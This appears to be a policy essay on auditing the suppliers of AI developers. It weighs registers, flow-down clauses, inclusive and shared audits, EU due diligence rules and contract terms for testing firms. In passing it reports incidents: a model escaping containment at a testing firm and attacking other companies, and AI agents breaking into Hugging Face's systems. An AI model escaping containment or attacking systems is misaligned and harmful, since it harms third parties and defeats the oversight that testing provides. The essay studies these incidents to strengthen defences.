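European financial supervisors used the registers to designate critical providers in November 2025, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*, a law firm's summary, counts 19 providers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and data-centre operators. The designations show that registers can identify suppliers that many firms share, but not that banking has become safer. Supervisors could have guessed without a register that banks rely on Amazon and Microsoft. The specialist financial technology firms on the list are a better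 test of what the registers add, because an outsider might not have thought of them.

In a trial run of the registers, firms entered wrong identifiers, left mandatory fields blank and used the wrong date formats, according to the consultancy EY. The supervisors told firms to put data quality before completeness if they had to choose. That makes sense for finding large shared suppliers, but an incomplete register is likely to leave out an obscure subcontractor at tier three.

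If AI developers had filed registers like these, a regulator could have looked up Irregular's other clients, including Google, as soon as Anthropic disclosed its incidents. But a register of contracts would probably have missed free software such as LiteLLM.

A list of everyone who holds model weights would also interest thieves. This is a realistic worry, because the group that reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview used information that hackers had taken from Mercor. Under DORA, the supervisors publish the names of the critical providers but not the registers. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) similarly lets companies leave details out of their sustainability reports if disclosing them would endanger their own security or someone else's. An AI register could also omit addresses and network details, and record only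 who has what kind of access. Some of the names are already public, because suppliers like to advertise their clients. The combined register would still attract thieves, so a regulator should collect it only if it can protect it.

### Flow-down clauses in American defence contracts

A supplier can appear in a register and still have terrible security. The US Department of Defense therefore imposes duties on suppliers through its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The programme protects federal contract information, which is unpublished material about a contract, and a more sensitive category called controlled unclassified information. It works like this:

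1. The department states in a contract which level of certification the work needs.
2. A company that wants the contract shows a passing assessment, and affirms that it still complies, for every system that will handle the information.
3. The winning company works out which subcontractors will handle the information and writes the appropriate level into their contracts.
4. Those subcontractors do the same with their own suppliers, until the information goes no further.

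A company cannot win a contract without the assessment it requires, according to the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024). The regulation's subcontractor section, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 170.23*, applies "at all tiers", but only to companies that process, store or transmit protected information. A fourth-tier machine shop that receives a controlled drawing therefore has to comply, while a first-tier caterer is exempt because it handles no protected information. Requirements are lighter for subcontractors that receive only the less sensitive information.

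The department had already tried flow-down clauses without verification. Secureframe's *Flowdown requirements* describes an older clause that requires contractors to pass on to subcontractors security standards and a duty to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. According to SSE's *CMMC Compliance Requirements Explained for Subcontractors*, contractors had vouched for their own compliance since 2017, and the department created CMMC because protection across the supply chain was inadequate and inconsistent. Secureframe and SSE both sell compliance services, so they have an interest in stressing the need for checks. Still, the department probably would not have built a new certification system if it had thought the old clause was working.

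It is too early to tell whether CMMC works better, because the rule that puts it into contracts took effect only in November 2025 and nobody seems to have compared breaches before and after. Some of the checking is still paperwork. Smithers' *CMMC Compliance Doesn't Stop at Your Front Door* recommends that contractors verify their subcontractors with assessment scores and a questionnaire. But a false answer is riskier than in an ordinary vendor questionnaire, because it can lead to liability under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. An AI developer misled by a supplier would usually have to rely on a breach-of-contract claim.

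The most common complaint about flow-down clauses is that they burden small vendors. The department estimates that CMMC affects more than 220,000 companies, most of them small or medium-sized. A $50,000 assessment would take 5 per cent of annual revenue from a firm with sales of $1 million, but 0.05 per cent from one with sales of $100 million. Developers could reduce the burden by paying for the assessment themselves or by giving small vendors less sensitive material. This would also serve their own interests, because if the cost drives small labelling and testing firms out of business, developers will have to share the few that remain, and a fault at any one of those will affect more developers.

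A vendor might also evade the clause by passing work to a firm without disclosing it. Under CMMC each company checks the next one down, as Pivot Point Security (2025) explains, so if one company hides a subcontractor, that firm and any below it can go unchecked. The clothing middleman's records suggest how common this could be. A clause gives the developer grounds to sue once it discovers the hidden firm, but does little to help the developer discover it.

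Developers have one advantage over clothing brands, which is that a labelling contractor can work on files that never leave the developer's own system. The developer can then see which accounts opened the files, when, and from which country. A contractor could still share accounts or photograph the screen, but secretly sending 10,000 files to another firm becomes much harder than secretly sending a box of shirts to another factory.

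A flow-down clause for AI testing firms also needs to require checks on containment. CMMC is meant to stop information from leaking out of a supplier's computers, but at Irregular the model itself got out and attacked other companies. A testing firm could have met every rule about storing its clients' secrets and still have left the internet connection open.

### Inclusive and carve-out audits

A developer can ask its auditor to test a vendor directly. If a subcontractor operates some of a company's controls, the company's SOC 2 report can be either carve-out or inclusive. A carve-out report describes the subcontractor's role and lists the controls the company assumes the subcontractor has, but the accountant does not test them. For an inclusive report, the accountant tests the subcontractor's controls along with the company's own, and the subcontractor signs a statement about its controls.

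Suppose OpenAI had a SOC 2 report covering its work at Abilene. If the report carved out Oracle, it would list an assumption that somebody controls access to the building. A careful reader would then ask for Oracle's report. If that report carved out Crusoe, the reader would need Crusoe's report to learn anything about the guards. The reports might also cover different periods. If OpenAI's report covered January to December and Oracle's ended in September, the reader would have only Oracle's word for the last three months, usually in a short document called a bridge letter.

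An inclusive report would put everything in one document, but Oracle and Crusoe would have to agree to it. A cloud company with thousands of customers has little reason to let each customer's accountant inspect it and will normally offer its own report instead, so carve-outs are much more common. Nobody seems to have compared breaches at companies that used the two methods, so the case for inclusive audits depends mainly on the argument that an auditor learns more by testing a control than by assuming it exists.

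Inclusive audits also have the usual limits of a SOC 2 report. Attackers compromised LiteLLM in March 2026. The company announced a new report on 8 September, and a second attack on its release process followed on 21 October. Neither audit method would necessarily have covered Aqua Security, whose scanner was the starting point of the March attack, because an accountant might well regard a free scanner as a tool rather than a subcontractor.

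Vendors may object that an inclusive audit would expose their trade secrets. A testing firm sells its methods, and a developer's auditor who has studied them could pass them on to the developer or use them for a rival. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest using AI to summarise material too sensitive to share, and publishing a redacted report while giving the full one to the company's board. They point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, penetration testers and potential buyers.

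These arrangements would probably satisfy most vendors, since an auditor can check whether the test machines can reach the internet without copying the vendor's test questions. The problem is harder at a compute supplier, where an auditor may need to examine firmware that belongs to a chip maker. EU sustainability rules offer a possible compromise. They let companies omit trade secrets from their published reports, subject to assurance, so an outsider can still check whether the omission is justified.

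### One audit for every buyer

Electronics companies faced a worse version of the Abilene problem. A 2010 US law requires listed companies that need tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold for their products to report whether the metal may have come from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbours, where the trade has financed armed groups. A phone maker can be many tiers of suppliers away from a mine. Smelters mix ore from different places, which makes it practically impossible to tell where the metal came from.

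The industry therefore concentrated on smelters, because there are only a few hundred of them, far fewer than there are mines or buyers. Each company asks its suppliers which smelters they use, and the suppliers ask their own suppliers until somebody can answer. The Responsible Minerals Initiative, an industry group, arranges for independent auditors to check how the smelters buy their ore, and publishes a list of those that pass. Buyers can consult the list instead of auditing the smelters themselves.

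AI developers could save a lot of work in the same way. Suppose five developers have 20 suppliers each. Eight of these suppliers serve all five developers, and each of the others serves only one. If each developer audits all its own suppliers, they carry out 5 × 20 = 100 audits. If they share a single audit of each common supplier, they need 5 × 12 = 60 separate audits plus 8 shared ones, or 68 in total, which is 32 per cent fewer. Each common supplier receives one audit team instead of five, which is a much bigger relief for a company with 35 employees.

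| Arrangement | Audits of unshared suppliers | Audits of common suppliers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every developer audits separately | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| One shared audit of each common supplier | 60 | 8 | 68 |
| Two shared audits by different auditors | 60 | 16 | 76 |

The last row deals with a weakness of sharing. Suppose an auditor has a 50 per cent chance of noticing a serious fault. If five auditors visit separately and their chances are independent, there is about a 97 per cent chance that at least one will notice it, compared with 50 per cent for a single shared audit. Adding a second shared audit by a different firm raises the chance from 50 to 75 per cent and still leaves the total 24 below the original 100. In practice, 97 per cent is too high, because auditors with the same checklist tend to miss the same faults. And if one of the five finds something, a confidentiality agreement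 may prevent the other four clients from hearing about it.

Buyers who share a report all learn of a supplier's failings at once, so a careless supplier risks losing more than one client. Competitors that agree to drop a supplier could violate competition law, so it would be safer for them to share the findings and decide separately.

The evidence from the minerals trade is mixed. Hundreds of smelters have joined the audits, so this kind of audit can reach companies most buyers have never dealt with. But the US Government Accountability Office concluded in 2024 that the reporting rule had not reduced violence in eastern Congo. That finding concerns the rule as a whole, though, and smelter audits should not be expected to end a war.

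The audits' main weakness is that a smelter has to rely on other people's records of where its ore came from. In 2022 the campaign group Global Witness alleged that smuggled ore and ore from mines under militia control had entered the supply chain with tags from ITSCI, the main tagging scheme in the region. ITSCI rejected the allegations. If the allegations are true, an auditor could have found a tag for every sack at the smelter and still been wrong about which mine the ore came from. Similarly, a large labelling contractor could have complete records for files that an unauthorised firm had actually labelled.

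A shared audit would help protect evaluation contractors' independence from developers. A developer that audits its own tester can use the audit to punish it. If the tester reports that a model is dangerous, the developer can cite inadequate paperwork as a reason to hire someone else. *The illusion of assurance*, an article by SOMO, a Dutch research group that investigates multinationals, describes a mining case in which two certifiers refused to certify a Brazilian dam because of safety concerns. The owner dismissed them and found another firm that certified it under lower criteria. The dam collapsed in 2019 and killed more than 270 people.

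Someone other than the developer should therefore choose the auditor who inspects a testing firm. The auditor should examine the firm's security and containment, but not its conclusions about the models. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop developers from shopping for favourable auditors, and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also propose an official "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that oversees financial auditing, with the power to withdraw accreditation. Such a body could also supervise shared audits. A club of developers would be cheaper to set up but would have much the same conflict of interest as the industry-financed monitor in the Honduran factory dispute.

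### Which design suits which vendor

No design is best for all three types of vendor, partly because they differ so much in size and in how often their work changes.

| Design | Compute suppliers | Labelling contractors | Evaluation contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | Good, because there are few companies and contracts last for years | Poor, unless developers update it for every project | Good for finding shared testers, but says nothing about their networks |
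| Flow-down clauses | Weak, because large suppliers can refuse the terms | Useful, though a contractor can hide a subcontractor | Good, if the clauses cover containment |
| Inclusive audit | Unlikely, because a large cloud company will offer its own report | Possible in offices, but hard when people work from home | Good, because an auditor can check the test machines directly |
| Shared audit | Good, because many developers use the same few companies | Good for large contractors, but misses small ones | Good, and gives one client less power over the tester |

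Registers have another gap when it comes to labelling. DORA does not require identifiers for self-employed subcontractors, and Mercor's experts are independent contractors. A register modelled on DORA's could therefore list Mercor accurately but omit almost everyone who does its work.

The designs can also support one another. A register would show developers which suppliers they share, and a flow-down clause could oblige those suppliers to accept a shared audit. Without the register, five developers might unknowingly pay for five audits of the same company.

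### Europe's dispute over direct suppliers

Whichever design a regulator chooses, it has to decide how far down the supply chain a company must look. The EU has recently argued about this at length. Its due diligence directive, adopted in 2024, requires very large companies to look for harm to human rights and the environment in their own operations and supply chains. In February 2025, the European Commission proposed limiting the in-depth part of the search to direct business partners.

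The proposal, reproduced by EU Monitor, made two exceptions. A company would have to look further if it had "plausible information" about harm at an indirect partner, or if it had added an intermediary artificially to get around the limit. The second exception directly addresses evasion one tier further down. The first is less useful against it because plausible information about a well-hidden subcontractor emerges only when something goes wrong, as with Tazreen, whose name could have come up only after the fire.

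Member states' governments and the Parliament's lead negotiator also initially favoured a limit to direct partners, according to Shift, a non-profit that advises companies on human rights. Shift opposed the limit, as did other campaigners and some businesses. It argued that the limit offered "only the illusion of simplification", because companies are already expected to look further, both under other laws and by lenders and investors. The German think tank cep also doubted that the limit would save companies much, because they would still have some duties towards indirect partners. Under the Commission's proposal, for instance, a company would have had to ask its direct partners to promise to pass its code of conduct on to their own suppliers.

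The opponents of the limit won. Under the directive as amended in February 2026, a company first identifies the general areas where harm is most likely and most severe. It then assesses those areas in depth, however many tiers away they are. It may start with direct partners only if harm is equally likely or equally severe in several areas. If an AI developer decided that the labelling of violent material in low-wage countries was its most serious risk, it would have to assess that work even if a staffing agency at tier two employed the workers.

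Companies got some relief. They may ask a business partner for information only when they need it. If the partner has fewer than 5,000 employees, they may ask only when they cannot reasonably get the information elsewhere. They can collect information through industry schemes, so a small supplier does not have to answer the same questions from ten customers. These limits would protect nearly every testing firm and many labelling contractors.

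But the limits can leave harm undiscovered. In the first stage, a company relies on information reasonably available to it, which as a rule excludes asking business partners. The clothing middleman learned about its unauthorised subcontractors by asking where each order was. A company that follows the EU procedure might never ask, and if it has taken appropriate measures, it will not face a penalty for harm it failed to find.

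Critics of tracing also worry that it dilutes responsibility. If five developers rely on one shared audit, each can blame the auditor when something goes wrong, as the organisations involved with Ali Enterprises blamed one another. SOMO warns that authorities may accept certificates in place of due diligence, and cites signs of forced labour it found on certified coffee plantations in Brazil. The amended directive partly guards against this. Companies that used independent verification, industry schemes or contract clauses can still be liable for damage under national law, and their liability does not cancel that of their suppliers. However, the amendment also removed the EU-wide liability rules, so a victim's chances of redress will depend more on the country.

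The directive will have little direct effect on AI suppliers for some time. It applies from July 2029 to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and a turnover above €1.5 billion, and to foreign companies with a turnover above that amount in the EU. It is also limited to human rights and the environment, so it could cover the treatment of labelling workers but would not normally cover the theft of model weights. An audit standard could still follow the directive's two-stage search.

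### Contract terms proposed after the testing incidents

Developers can learn more about their vendors without waiting for a regulator. After the incidents at Irregular, a columnist in SC Media proposed three unusually specific terms for contracts with testing firms, though these are not an industry standard.

Under the first, the testing firm keeps a dated record of every run. For each run, it records the version of the test environment, the network access actually in force, the permitted targets, the model and its safeguards, whether other clients shared the environment, and where the firm keeps the evidence. This record is more useful than a promise that "the environment is isolated" because the client can still consult it if the promise turns out to be wrong.

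A record copied from Irregular's planned settings would have been wrong, so the firm would have had to generate the record by trying to open a connection from the test machine. If it had done that before each run, it would also have had a chance to stop the test.

The next term requires the testing firm to notify a client about a serious defect in any system the client's runs passed through, even if the defect was found during someone else's test. Contracts usually require notice only when something happens to the client's own data or project. Irregular told OpenAI promptly, but no public account shows that a contract required it to. A less conscientious firm might have told its largest clients first and a small one much later.

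A client could ask the testing firm to check all its past runs against the faulty configuration and report the result. Even though Anthropic had its own records, it missed the January incident in its first review. A separate list of affected runs from Irregular might have revealed the gap earlier.

The column explains why such a search often fails. By the time anyone asks, the firm may have deleted its logs, or nobody may have recorded which runs used which settings. The people who ran the test may not know how another team maintained the environment. Seven months passed between the January incident and its discovery in August, so a firm that deleted its logs after six months could not have helped. With well-kept records, investigators can reconstruct what happened, as they did after Hugging Face recovered roughly 17,600 actions by the AI agents that had broken into its systems.

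These terms would raise costs for small testing firms, but probably by much less than a full outside audit would. Software can produce a run record automatically, and nobody could do it by hand for a review the size of Anthropic's, which covered 141,006 runs. Storing transcripts for a year or more costs money and creates another collection of sensitive material that could be stolen. The firm could keep the short record for years and delete the full transcript sooner, although the transcript is needed to tell whether the model attacked anyone.

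The records would also help the developer's auditor, who could choose 20 runs at random and ask the testing firm for the records of each. Missing records would be an important finding, and the auditor could make it without entering the firm's premises or seeing another client's data. If the firm produced the records, the auditor would still need to check that the entries were true, for example by repeating the connection test on a few machines.

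### Tracing by tier or by access

An audit standard could define the suppliers it covers by their distance from the developer. The Commission's proposal did this by concentrating on direct partners. Thiergart and colleagues' draft security standard would have developers list suppliers at every tier and rank them by how critical they are. The Department of Defense ignores distance and covers suppliers that handle protected information. DORA focuses on suppliers that support critical functions, and the EU's due diligence directive now focuses on the most serious harm.

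For AI, the closest equivalent to the defence rule would cover every company with access to model weights, unreleased models or training data. Nobody seems to have proposed exactly this rule. The EU code of practice comes close for weights, because developers who sign it have to record where their weights are stored. The organisation-wide audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would lead auditors to some of the same suppliers.

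A hypothetical developer has 20 direct suppliers, each with 10 suppliers of its own. Auditing the direct suppliers takes 20 audits, and auditing both tiers takes 220. If only 6 direct suppliers and 9 second-tier suppliers can reach the three protected assets, auditing only those with access takes 15 audits. That is fewer than auditing the direct suppliers alone, and it includes the second-tier suppliers that could do the most damage.

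The cases in earlier sections show where the two approaches differ.

| Supplier | Tier | Audit of direct suppliers only | Audit of suppliers with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | One | Included | Included |
| A developer's office caterer | One | Included | Left out |
| Crusoe, at Abilene | Two | Left out | Included, because its staff can reach the machines |
| The firms that supplied raters to GlobalLogic | Two | Left out | Included, if the ratings count as training data |
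| LiteLLM, as a supplier to Mercor | Two | Left out | Included only if software counts |
| Aqua Security | Three | Left out | Probably left out |

Access is the better basis for deciding whom to audit, because it concentrates effort on companies that can cause serious harm. It also makes evasion harder. A vendor can move work from tier two to tier three by setting up a subsidiary, and a rule based on tiers would miss the subsidiary. An access rule still covers it, because it needs the files to do the work, although an auditor still has to discover that it exists.

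The last two rows of the table show the main difficulty. Aqua Security's scanner started the chain of attacks that probably led to Mercor, and Aqua didn't need access to any developer's training data for that to happen. An access rule that covered everyone whose software could start such a chain would include thousands of volunteers who maintain free programs, too many to audit. It is more realistic for a vendor to keep a list of the software it runs, fix each program to a known version, and check the list when news of an attack breaks.

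A rule based on access to data would also leave out chip factories, since a factory has no access to the weights but could alter the hardware that will hold them. The rule should cover companies that can change the protected systems as well as those that can read from them. If Bloomberg is right about how outsiders reached Mythos, it should probably also cover companies that know a lot about a developer's practices.

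An auditor's questions should depend on the work a supplier does, not only on what it can access. OpenAI's contractor Sama would have qualified for an audit because it labelled training data, but an auditor who checked only passwords and door locks could have missed how little the workers earned and what they had to read. For labelling, the auditor would also have to ask about pay, hours and counselling, and speak to workers away from their managers.

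Developers would find a list of suppliers with access to their unreleased models easier to keep up to date than a full map of their supply chains. Before a direct supplier can work on an unreleased model, the developer has to create an account or send a file. An auditor can compare the records of those accounts and transfers with the list of suppliers and ask about any name that appears in only one. To trace subcontractors, the auditor would need the same records from the direct supplier, and the developer would have to secure the right to see them before sharing anything with that supplier.
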